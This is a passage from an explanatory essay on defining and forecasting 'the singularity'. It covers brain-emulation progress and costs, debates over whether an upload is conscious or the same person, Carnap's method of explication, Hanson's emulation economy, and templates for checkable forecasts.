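| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | 0.08 | 160 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80% |
| Mouse | 70 million | 420–460 | 900,000 | 0.2%, mostly uncorrected | 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 1.2 million | 2.4 billion | Less than 0.0001%, mostly uncorrected | About 100 |

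(The online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives about half these data sizes for mice and people, apparently because it counts one byte per point.)

Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes the male fly's map, which also covers the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Researchers have imaged a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but by early 2025 they had corrected the tracings of only about 1,700 axons by hand.

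The worm is the most discouraging case because it has only 300 neurons and scientists have had its wiring diagram for forty years. Still, nobody has built a virtual worm that does everything a real one does, including learning which smells mean food, so emulation evidently requires much more than a wiring diagram. A volunteer project called OpenWorm has been modeling the whole animal since 2011. The best recent models can crawl in a realistic zigzag and respond to simple sensations, and others can predict the worm's neural activity for about 20 seconds.

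### What the uploaded fly did

In March 2026 Michael Andregg of Eon Systems, a small San Francisco company, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* describes the video that made the claim famous. In the video, a virtual fly walks around a sandpit looking for pieces of banana and sometimes stops to groom itself. A flickering cloud of dots in the shape of a fly's brain appears beside it.

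*We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) lists four ingredients of the brain model: the map of connections, the strength of each connection (which Eon took from its number of synapses), a label for whether each neuron excites or inhibits its targets, and a simple rule for when neurons fire. Under this rule, called leaky integrate-and-fire, a neuron's voltage V follows dV/dt = −V/τ + I, where I is the input from other neurons and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V drops back.

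Andregg credits the fly with "91% behavior accuracy". Zanichelli and colleagues report the same figure for an earlier model by Philip Shiu, on which Eon built. That model got 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions right, mainly about the circuits for feeding and grooming. So the figure most likely measures how well the brain model predicts experiments on particular neurons, not how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one. (Shiu is also an author of the 2025 report and owns shares in Eon.)

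The link between brain and body is weaker still. Nobody had scanned the fly's body, so Eon could not follow its motor neurons to its muscles. The company instead connected brain signals that accompany certain movements to an existing virtual body called NeuroMechFly. An earlier version of that body had already learned to walk realistically without a model of the whole brain. Two weeks after the announcement, researchers showed that a network based on the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, could also control a virtual fly, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. If software can learn to connect a worm's brain to a fly's body, lifelike walking is very weak evidence that the brain model is right.

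On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, Eon's fly is part of the way to a functional emulation. It can't be a species-generic one, because Andregg acknowledges that its connections never change and it forms no long-term memories. The individual grade would require evidence about the particular fly whose brain was mapped. Genetically identical flies differ in lasting habits, such as whether they tend to turn left or right, so a future team could record a fly's habits for several days, scan its brain and check whether the emulation turns the same way. That experiment would be much more impressive than the video. Still, a model this simple got most of its predictions about feeding and grooming right, which is good evidence that the wiring alone contains a lot of information.

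### From a cubic millimetre to a human brain

The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to see synapses is a 1.05-cubic-millimetre slab of temporal cortex from an epilepsy operation. It contains about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses, and its images fill 1,400 terabytes. A whole brain is about 1.14 million times larger, so its images would fill 1.6 billion terabytes, about a tenth of the world's digital storage in 2025. Storage is the easiest part of uploading to solve, because existing software can compress such images by up to 128 times. That would reduce the total to about 12.5 million terabytes, which a few large data centres could hold.

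Microscopes are a bigger problem. The fastest electron microscopes use 91 beams and can image perhaps 200 million points a second when run continuously. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a human brain has 1.2 × 10^21 points, so one machine would take 190,000 years to image it and 19,000 machines would take ten. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000 machines for the same period, which allows for slower operation. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, buying them would cost $15 billion to $300 billion.

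Then someone has to correct the tracing. Experts needed more than three and a half hours for each neuron in the human sample. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. Google's PATHFINDER, an AI tool released in 2025, has made the work much faster. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* puts its speed at about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. If those are hours of human work, a mouse brain would take about 3,300 working years and a human brain about 9 million.

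The essay, by someone who worked on the 2025 report, concludes that researchers could now map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Only two years before PATHFINDER, the Wellcome Trust estimated that this would take up to 17 years and that proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. At the new price per cubic millimetre, mapping a human brain would cost about $270 billion. That is probably too low, because large brains are harder to preserve and slice evenly and have longer axons. The money would also pay only for a map, and much work would remain after that, as it has for the worm.

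### How much computing an emulation needs

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power for a human brain at each level of detail and extended two trends to find when it would be available:

| Level of detail | Calculations per second | Memory in terabytes | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary-computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that fire | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2033 | 2068 |
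| Chemicals inside neurons | 10^25 | 1 million | 2044 | 2087 |
| Proteins | 10^26 | 10 million | 2048 | 2093 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 | 2111 | 2201 |

They labelled both sets of dates as the earliest for a computer costing $1 million. But the supercomputer dates start from Roadrunner, the fastest machine of 2008, which cost far more than that, so they are better read as dates for the world's largest computers. On that reading the first forecast was good, since a supercomputer passed 10^18 calculations a second in 2022, three years later than predicted.

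Uncertainty about how much detail an emulation needs affects the estimated date much more than the exact trend in computing power does. Simulating the chemistry inside neurons, rather than just their firing, takes ten million times as much computation and delays the date by 25 to 45 years. If an emulation has to track individual molecules, no computer that people know how to build could run it.

Lu and colleagues have simulated 86 billion simple neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. The model had 47.8 trillion connections, less than a third of the number in the human neocortex alone. The team set most of the wiring statistically, using averages from brain scans, so the model does not emulate any particular person. Since computers can already run a network of this size, computing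 power is no longer the main obstacle, unless emulation turns out to need much finer detail.

### When it might happen

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil called the end of the 2030s a conservative projection for uploading, mainly because he expected computers and brain scanners to keep improving exponentially. Both have improved a great deal. But his argument does not include a date for working out how synapses behave, or for recording enough living brains to check the answer, which is a problem for his forecast.

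Neuroscientists expect to wait much longer. In a separate survey, *What Are Memories Made Of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues questioned 312 of them. The median respondent expected an emulation of a worm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125, and put the chance of ever emulating a brain from preserved tissue at about 40 per cent. Most agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections, but they disagreed about which physical details an emulation must capture. Experts on memory are not necessarily good forecasters, and those who gave a date a century away may have meant only that they don't expect it in their lifetimes.

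A crude calculation that assumes the past pace of brain mapping continues gives dates similar to the neuroscientists'. The largest complete wiring diagram grew from 300 neurons in 1986 to about 140,000 in 2024, doubling every 4.3 years. At that rate, researchers would map a mouse brain around 2062 and a human brain around 2106. The calculation deserves little confidence because it uses only two data points.

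People closer to the work are more hopeful. According to the Asimov Press essay, a human brain will likely run on a computer within the next few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts this "a few decades away". Both draw on the 2025 report, which someone from the Allen Institute helped to write, so the two estimates are not independent. The forecasting site Metaculus has asked whether brain emulation will be the first route to human-level digital intelligence, and its forecasters have long considered this unlikely.

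AI research has already shortened the wait, as PATHFINDER shows, and could shorten it much more. None of these forecasts fully accounts for the possibility that AI will replace the best human researchers within a few years. If it does, the neuroscientists' date for humans is probably decades too late. But AI will not speed up every step equally. Proofreading has accounted for more than 95 per cent of the cost of mapping mammal brains with electron microscopes. If AI did all of it for free, the cost would fall to less than a twentieth, and microscopes and tissue would then limit progress. Experiments on living animals also take time, however clever the experimenter is.

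So superintelligence will probably come first. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers the hope that emulated people could help humanity through the development of superintelligence. By the forecasts above, emulated people would arrive decades too late to do so unless AI sped up the development of emulation. In that case uploading would be a result of the superintelligence singularity, as in Moravec's story.

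### Whether the emulation is conscious

If someone does emulate a human brain, there is a good test for the individual grade. Before the scan, the customer writes down a hundred facts that nobody else knows and that appear in no digital record, and leaves the list with a lawyer. If the emulation gets ninety right, it can't be an imitation trained on the customer's e-mails. But the result would show only that the memories had survived, and people disagree about whether a program with those memories must also have experiences. Andregg admits that nobody knows what, if anything, Eon's fly experiences.

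Functionalists think a mind is what a brain does, so a faithful emulation would be conscious whatever hardware it runs on. Others think the material matters. Anil Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive. According to Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, and an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness even while running a perfect emulation. On either view, the emulation could still insist that it is conscious, as the original would, so its behaviour cannot show whether functionalism or one of these views is right.

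The philosopher David Chalmers argues that a patient's consciousness would most likely stay the same if surgeons replaced their neurons one at a time with chips that responded to every input exactly as the neurons did. Since each chip would affect its neighbours just as the old neuron had, the patient's behaviour would never change. If the patient weren't conscious at the end, their consciousness must have either vanished at some point or faded along the way. Vanishing all at once would be very strange, because a single neuron would then make the difference between a full mental life and none. If consciousness faded, a patient halfway through would have only dim experiences but sincerely report vivid ones, although nothing was wrong with their reasoning. Chalmers finds this implausible too.

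The weakest step is probably the one about fading. People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients with brain damage, for example, are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers would reply that those patients have something wrong with their thinking, but the patient with the chips does not. However, someone who believes that consciousness depends on living cells should expect this kind of error, since the chips produce the patient's reports whether or not the patient experiences anything. The argument therefore makes that belief look odd but does not refute it.

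Susan Schneider objects in *Artificial You* (2019) that nobody knows whether such chips are possible. A chip might need to share so many of a neuron's properties that only another neuron would do. She proposes an experiment in which surgeons replace a small part of the brain that supports conscious experience with a chip and ask the patient whether anything has gone missing. If every type of chip failed, that would be evidence against conscious machines of that kind. The test is useful for detecting bad chips, but a chip that reproduced everything the neurons did would also reproduce the patient's answer that nothing had changed.

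### Whether it is the same person

Chalmers extends the argument to survival. In his example, surgeons replace 1 per cent of a man's brain each month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that he dies in any particular month, and if he survives every month, he survives the whole process. Chalmers then imagines shorter intervals, down to hours and seconds, and asks why the speed should matter.

Current research, however, does not lead to gradual replacement. In the procedure scientists are developing, the brain is dead and sliced before the emulation starts, so the emulation is a copy made from a record. Chalmers recognizes the strongest objection to treating this copy as the original person. If a scanner could read the brain without damaging it, the person scanned could get up and talk to the emulation. They would clearly be two people, and the original would not agree to die just because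 the emulation was running. It is hard to see how destroying the brain first could make the copy the same person.

Schneider makes a similar objection using several copies. A company could run the same file on two computers. The two emulations would soon have different experiences, so they can't both be the one person who was scanned, and neither has a better claim to be that person. She thinks that people, like other concrete things, persist by following an unbroken path through space and time, whereas a file can be in many places at once. On her view, you die, and the scan preserves information about you as a detailed biography does. She also doubts that gradual replacement would work, for the same reason she warns against too many enhancements.

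Some philosophers, following Derek Parfit, reply that identity is not what people should care about. They argue that if someone wakes up with your memories, character and plans, you have most of what matters in survival, even if two such people wake up. Sandberg and Bostrom leave room for this view, since their highest grade accepts either the same person or "a surviving continuer". Because the disagreement is partly about what to value, no scan or interview could settle it.

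In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and Chalmers, just over half of the philosophers leaned towards the view that someone whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation dies, and a little over a quarter leaned towards survival. A forecaster who uses the uploading definition therefore has to specify which grade of emulation counts. Scientists could agree to within a year or so on the date of the first individual emulation of a human. But if the definition requires the person to survive, half of the philosophers could conclude from the same machine that the singularity had not happened.

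## Choosing between the definitions

A definition of the singularity is a poor basis for a forecast if half of the experts who use it can look at a working machine and deny that the singularity has happened, though the definition might serve other purposes well. The twentieth-century philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed a method for judging whether a proposed definition improves on a vague word, and it works for "singularity."

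### Carnap's four tests

Carnap called his method explication, which means replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one. He began by making clear which uses of the word were at issue, with examples, counterexamples and synonyms. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, he then set four requirements for the replacement:

- It should be similar enough to the old concept to take its place.
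- It should be exact, so that people can tell which cases fall under it.
- It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant that people can use it to state many general laws.
- It should be simple, as far as the other three requirements allow.

These criteria are all matters of degree, and a new definition can be less similar to the old concept if it does better on the others. People used to count whales as fish, but biologists adopted a narrower concept of fish because it was more useful in research, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, is massive enough for gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets.

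Carnap's method allows a vague word more than one replacement, as in his own work on "confirm". If new data raise the probability of a theory from 1 to 10 per cent, they confirm it in the sense of adding support but not in the sense of making it likely. Philosophers who mixed the two senses could derive the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. Carnap kept both concepts and distinguished them, though he had confused them himself in parts of his book's first edition. Yudkowsky complains similarly about people who mash his three schools together into "Singularity paste".

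The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that to replace a concept is "to change the subject", and does not solve the problem people had with the old one. He had a point, because someone who asks whether the singularity is near because they hope not to die won't find the answer in a table of growth rates. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of the original words and disappear when people speak more exactly. In this case the hope doesn't disappear, but the person can ask when anyone could upload them and whether they would survive, without using the word "singularity".

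### The best case for each definition

The uploading definition specifies a definite achievement, and people can see what it would mean for them. People who hear that the economy will soon grow by 30 per cent a year still don't know whether they will live to see it, but if they could move into computers and survive, the death of their bodies need not be the end of them. The definition also has some basis in current usage. Fisher and Severini list the merger of human biology with machine intelligence, alongside the intelligence explosion and the event horizon, as one of the most consequential theories behind present-day forecasts of AI. The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam noticed that popular usage was moving towards digital minds of any kind, whether programmed or copied from brains. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he calls this a "softer singularity" but would not use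 the word "singularity" himself, because the arrival of such minds involves neither a vertical curve nor a horizon.

Kurzweil, who did the most to popularise the word "singularity", also treats uploading and the singularity as separate events. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that he expected uploading by 2030 and the singularity by 2045. *The Singularity Is Near* gives a later date for uploading, the end of the 2030s, but that is still several years before the singularity.

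Yudkowsky's objection to the Extropians' definition applies here too. He wants "an internal structure of argument, not just a definition", and asks what made their moment of fastest progress interesting apart from its name. "The singularity is when people can upload their minds" has the same problem until someone adds an argument about what would follow. There are such arguments, including one about economic growth, but they depend on how much an upload costs and how many copies people make, which the definition doesn't mention. Uploading also already has a clear name, and calling it the singularity as well makes the name less exact and adds nothing.

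The rate definition applies whether technology speeds up because of AI, emulated brains, better human brains or something nobody has thought of, so a forecaster who is wrong about the cause can still be right about the event. As usually worded, it is the vaguest of the four definitions, but it is the easiest to make exact because people can measure rates. Carnap observed that scientific concepts often develop from a quality ("warm") to a comparison ("warmer than") and then to a number ("25 degrees"). Descriptions of technological change can develop the same way, from "extraordinarily fast" to "faster than in any earlier decade" to "doubles within a year."

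*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) defines the singularity as a period in which major breakthroughs come within extremely short times, often understood as days or weeks, and together change the human condition within a timeframe that matters to one person's lifespan. Mentioning days or weeks makes the definition more precise. The lifespan condition rules out much less, because someone born in 1900 could have seen the first aeroplanes, antibiotics and a Moon landing before turning 70. The definition also doesn't specify which breakthroughs count as major.

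The horizon definition keeps the metaphor that gave the term its force. Yudkowsky calls it the original meaning, which is true of Vinge's 1983 article, though not of every passage in his later essay. The definition also describes what matters most to people who have to plan, since a fast change that everyone sees coming does much less harm to a pension or a career than a slower one that nobody expects. But it is hard to make precise, because whether the future is predictable depends on who is forecasting, what they want to know and how far ahead they look. It is also less fruitful than the other definitions, since not much follows from people being unable to foresee what comes next, except that they should avoid commitments they can't undo.

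The superintelligence definition gives a cause, so people can draw conclusions from it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes a loose sense of the word (ever faster change with unpredictable results), a very strict sense (speed and intelligence become infinite) and a moderate sense, Good's intelligence explosion, which he suggests is the core one. He then restates Good's reasoning as an argument with three premises. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that, if so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third is that, if that happens, there will soon be superintelligence, which he describes as at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Opponents can say which premise they reject. For example, someone who thinks each improvement will be harder than the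 last rejects the third premise but can accept the first two.

Chalmers also measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, so his conclusion does not depend on consciousness. A machine that produced superintelligent results would transform the world whether or not it experienced anything. This is a great practical advantage over the uploading definition, under which we would have to resolve disputes about consciousness and survival to know whether the singularity had happened.

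Its weakness is the scale it uses to measure intelligence. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* objects that Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom seem to treat intelligence as a single quantity by which every mind can be ranked. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, shows how much can depend on the choice of scale. Suppose the best possible chess program has intelligence 1, and a program that keeps improving has intelligence t at time t. The improving program approaches perfect play as t approaches 1, with no explosion in its intelligence. If someone instead measures intelligence as 1/(1 − I), where I is the old score, the same program becomes infinitely intelligent at t = 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since a program that scores 0.001 more than another is only slightly better. Forecasters can avoid the problem by testing for specific abilities, such as beating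 the best human experts in each of fifty listed fields, instead of "intelligence".

Simplicity hardly affects the choice. The uploading definition is the simplest to state, but Carnap ranked simplicity last among his criteria, and astronomers defined a planet by three conditions because they needed all three.

### Cases that separate the definitions

People who use different definitions can agree for years without noticing the difference, as long as they talk only about a future in which everything happens at once. It helps to imagine worlds in which only some of it happens:

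| Imagined world | Rate | Horizon | Superintelligence | Uploading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do every job about as well as people, output grows 40 per cent a year and nobody has uploaded | Yes | Depends on how well people forecast | No | No |
| One very rich person pays $300 billion, moves into a computer and survives, and output keeps growing 3 per cent a year | No | No | No | Yes |
| A machine far outthinks every human in every field, but its owners use it only to prove theorems | Not in the economy | Perhaps in mathematics | Yes | No |
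| Millions of cheap emulations of ordinary people do most of the work, and output doubles every month | Yes | Depends on how well people forecast | No | Yes, if the originals survived |

The first world is a serious possibility. Researchers on the subject often call growth in world output explosive when it exceeds 30 per cent a year, a rate that would double the economy in about 2.6 years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments and concludes that such growth seems plausible if AI can replace human labour across most of the economy, but that high confidence is unwarranted. It names several open questions, none of them about uploading: how strictly governments would regulate AI, which physical bottlenecks would remain, how much superhuman abilities would be worth and how quickly automation could happen. Under the uploading definition, the singularity would not have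 begun in that world even after the economy had doubled five times in about 13 years.

Early success in brain emulation might look like the second world, since mapping one human brain would cost hundreds of billions of dollars at recent prices. The upload would be one of the most remarkable events in history and would matter enormously to the customer, but the economy would gain only one worker. If that worker thought at an ordinary speed, forecasts would not need to change much.

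These worlds count most heavily against treating either uploading or rapid change as a sign of the other. But they show only that each can happen alone, and one could still cause the other.

### How cheap emulations could speed up the economy

The best-developed argument that uploading would lead to rapid change comes from the economist Robin Hanson in *Brain emulation economies* (2015). He explains that factories can produce machines quickly, but people take about two decades to raise and educate. As machines accumulate faster than people to run them, each new machine adds less output than the last. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, and Hanson thinks it is why modern growth has depended mainly on better technology.

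In a standard economic formula, output is proportional to K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is labour. The exponents match the division of income in rich countries, where about two thirds goes to wages. Doubling both K and L doubles output, but doubling K alone raises it by only 26 per cent.

Emulations would remove the limit because they are files, so a factory that makes computers could make workers as fast as it makes machines. The economy could then double as quickly as factories could double the number of workers and machines, even if technology did not improve. *Economics Of The Singularity*, an earlier article by Hanson in IEEE Spectrum, adds that the cost of computing has long fallen much faster than the economy has grown, so workers would keep getting cheaper. People would also use and study computers more as the economy sped up, which would make computers improve even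 faster.

The first upload would not make growth take off. Hanson expected the first machine to cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy perhaps thousands or less. Growth would take off only when renting an emulation cost substantially less than a human needs to live on. Emulations would then quickly dominate the economy, and most humans would have to retire and live on their investments.

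Hanson expects such an economy to double in a month, a week or even less. In *The Age of Em*, his book on the subject, he says it would double every few weeks. At one doubling a month, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year and 17 million-fold in two.

Hanson also supports these figures with history. By his estimates, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, and about every 900 years once they farmed. The industrial economy has doubled about every 15 years. Each change of era made growth 60 to 250 times as fast, and Hanson infers that another such change would bring the doubling time down to between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 actually gives a longer range, from 22 days to three months. At the recent growth rate of about 3 per cent, the economy takes 23 years to double, which gives a range of five weeks to nearly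 five months. Any of these speeds would still be far faster than today's growth, so the correction matters little for the rate definition. But Hanson estimates the size of a third jump from only two earlier ones, which are very weak evidence.

The theoretical argument is stronger, though it leaves out how long it takes to build things. A chip factory now takes years to build, and doubling the economy every month would require emulated workers and their machines to build factories dozens of times faster. The economist Bryan Caplan objected to the whole book in Econlib (2016). He was willing to suspend disbelief about emulations, but said the reasoning that followed "simply isn't very rigorous".

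A more basic limitation is that the mechanism requires only workers who can be copied, wherever they come from. Cold Takes' *The Duplicator* imagines a machine that copies living people without scanning their brains. Many copies of the biochemist Jennifer Doudna could work together in several sciences at once, and growth could become explosive because the supply of people would no longer limit it. AI systems that could do people's jobs would be just as easy to copy as emulations. Hanson guessed in 2008 that copying the brain was the best chance of getting human-level machine intelligence within a century. AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation since then, so if copied workers do transform the economy, they will probably be AI systems, and emulations would arrive after the change.

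Hanson's future also fits the uploading definition badly, because uploading would transform the economy even though almost nobody would have uploaded. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he expects people to upload only a few hundred brains, or perhaps a thousand, mostly those of exceptionally productive people, though there could be billions or trillions of copies. A thousand originals would be about one in eight million of the 8.3 billion people alive.

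### How rapid research could deliver uploading

Faster technological change could also help bring about uploading. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that AI more capable than leading scientists could speed up biology and neuroscience at least tenfold, so that researchers would make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He expected this to cure most mental illness. He considered uploading almost certainly possible in principle, but thought that technical and social obstacles would probably delay it beyond that period, even with powerful AI.

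This is a cautious forecast by Amodei's own standards. The neuroscientists who answered the 2025 survey put the emulation of a human brain about a century away. At ten times the speed, that work would take ten years, which is the very end of Amodei's period. He doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up because researchers have to repeat some slow experiments, and this also applies to uploading. For example, to test whether an emulated mouse learns as a real one does, scientists have to wait for the real mouse to learn.

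On this account, uploading follows the period of rapid change by ten years or more. Someone who used one word for both could not say this. Forecasters likewise need separate words for heavy rain and the flood it can cause, particularly when people want to know how long they have between the two.

### Whose time to count

Whether change is "fast" also depends on the observer. Hutter defines a singularity as infinite change in an observable quantity within a finite time, and asks who could observe it. He compares outsiders, who are ordinary people thinking at biological speed, with insiders, who are minds running as software, perhaps uploaded humans. The insiders' computers keep getting faster.

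If the computers speed up the insiders and their virtual surroundings equally, the insiders notice nothing, because their clocks, conversations and seasons all keep the same proportions. They could detect the change only by observing the outside world, which would seem to slow down. If their speed grew hyperbolically, they could live through an endless future while the outside world seemed to come to a halt before some fixed date.

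Outsiders would see the insiders' activity speed up until it became too fast to follow. For a while they could record events and replay them slowly, but they would fall further and further behind. Eventually the activity might look like random noise, because maximally compressed data is indistinguishable from noise. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might happen without anyone on either side seeing one.

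Under the rate definition, how fast change seems depends on how fast the observer's mind runs. Suppose the economy doubles every day. A mind that runs 1,000 times as fast as a human brain would experience each doubling as taking about 2.7 years, which is still faster growth than any country has sustained for long. Hanson expects some emulations to run at about that speed, but in an economy that doubles once a month, so they would experience each doubling as taking 83 years. Over a subjective career of 40 years, they would see output rise by about 40 per cent, whereas at today's 3 per cent growth, output more than triples over a human career of that length. Retired humans would call this growth the singularity, but the fastest emulations might consider it stagnation.

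Uploading could therefore change whether a person thought the singularity was happening. Someone who moved into a fast enough computer, perhaps to keep up, would find the world very slow.

The way time is measured can even change the shape of the growth. In Solomonoff's model, computer speed becomes infinite after four years of calendar time, but it grows exponentially forever in the AI researchers' subjective time. A forecast about rates should therefore specify calendar time.

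Faster minds are not necessarily more intelligent, and Chalmers treats a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion as logically independent. Ord proves what is needed to have both. If progress comes in separate generations, a quantity becomes infinite at a finite date only if the lengths of the generations add up to a finite time and the gains add up to infinity. Chalmers gives an example that meets both conditions, where each generation is twice as fast as the last and 10 per cent more intelligent.

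Naam describes gains that would fail the second test. He supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one 40 per cent more intelligent than itself. The next gain would be 19 per cent, and all the gains together would never more than double the first AI's intelligence. If each generation also ran twice as fast as the one before, there would be infinitely many generations within four years, but those after the tenth would be barely more intelligent than the tenth. Whether design gets harder that quickly is an open question, and a forecast of faster research doesn't settle it.

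### Wording a forecast

A checkable forecast needs a quantity or event, a threshold, a date and the evidence that would settle it. It should also give a probability, since few people who forecast a singularity think it is certain. One template works for all four definitions: "There is a __ per cent chance that [quantity or event] will reach [threshold] by [date], as shown by [evidence]."

For the rate definition, the completed statement might read:

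> There is a __ per cent chance that world economic output, after inflation, will be at least 30 per cent higher in some calendar year up to and including 2040 than in any earlier year, according to the World Bank's figures at the end of 2042.

A recovery from a deep slump doesn't count, because the comparison is with "any earlier year". Waiting until 2042 gives statisticians time to revise their first estimates. The statement doesn't mention AI or emulation, so two people with different views about the cause can bet on it. The 30 per cent threshold is partly arbitrary, and someone who prefers 20 or 100 can use that instead, as long as they choose it before the figures come in.

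For uploading, one might write:

> There is a __ per cent chance that, by the end of 2080, a computer model built from a scan of one person's brain will correctly answer at least 90 of 100 questions about that person's life. The result counts only if the person wrote and sealed the answers before the scan, no digital record contains them, and a laboratory with no stake in the result checks the model's answers against them.

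The date is only an example. The test is the one for the individual grade of emulation. To rule out lucky guesses, the laboratory should also put the same questions to a close relative and to a chatbot trained on the person's e-mails, and both should do much worse.

The same pattern can make a claim about causes testable. Hanson's argument, for instance, becomes a forecast that if renting an emulation ever costs less than half of what a human needs to live on, world output will double within one year at some point in the following ten years. If emulations became that cheap and growth stayed near 3 per cent, he would be wrong, even though people had uploaded their minds.

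Someone who defines the singularity as people surviving the move into computers has to include survival in any forecast of it, and will have trouble finding evidence that it happened. They could predict that most philosophers in a survey like Bourget and Chalmers's will say that the person survived. That forecast is clear and could be settled, but it would only show what philosophers believe, while the customer wants to know whether they will wake up after the upload.
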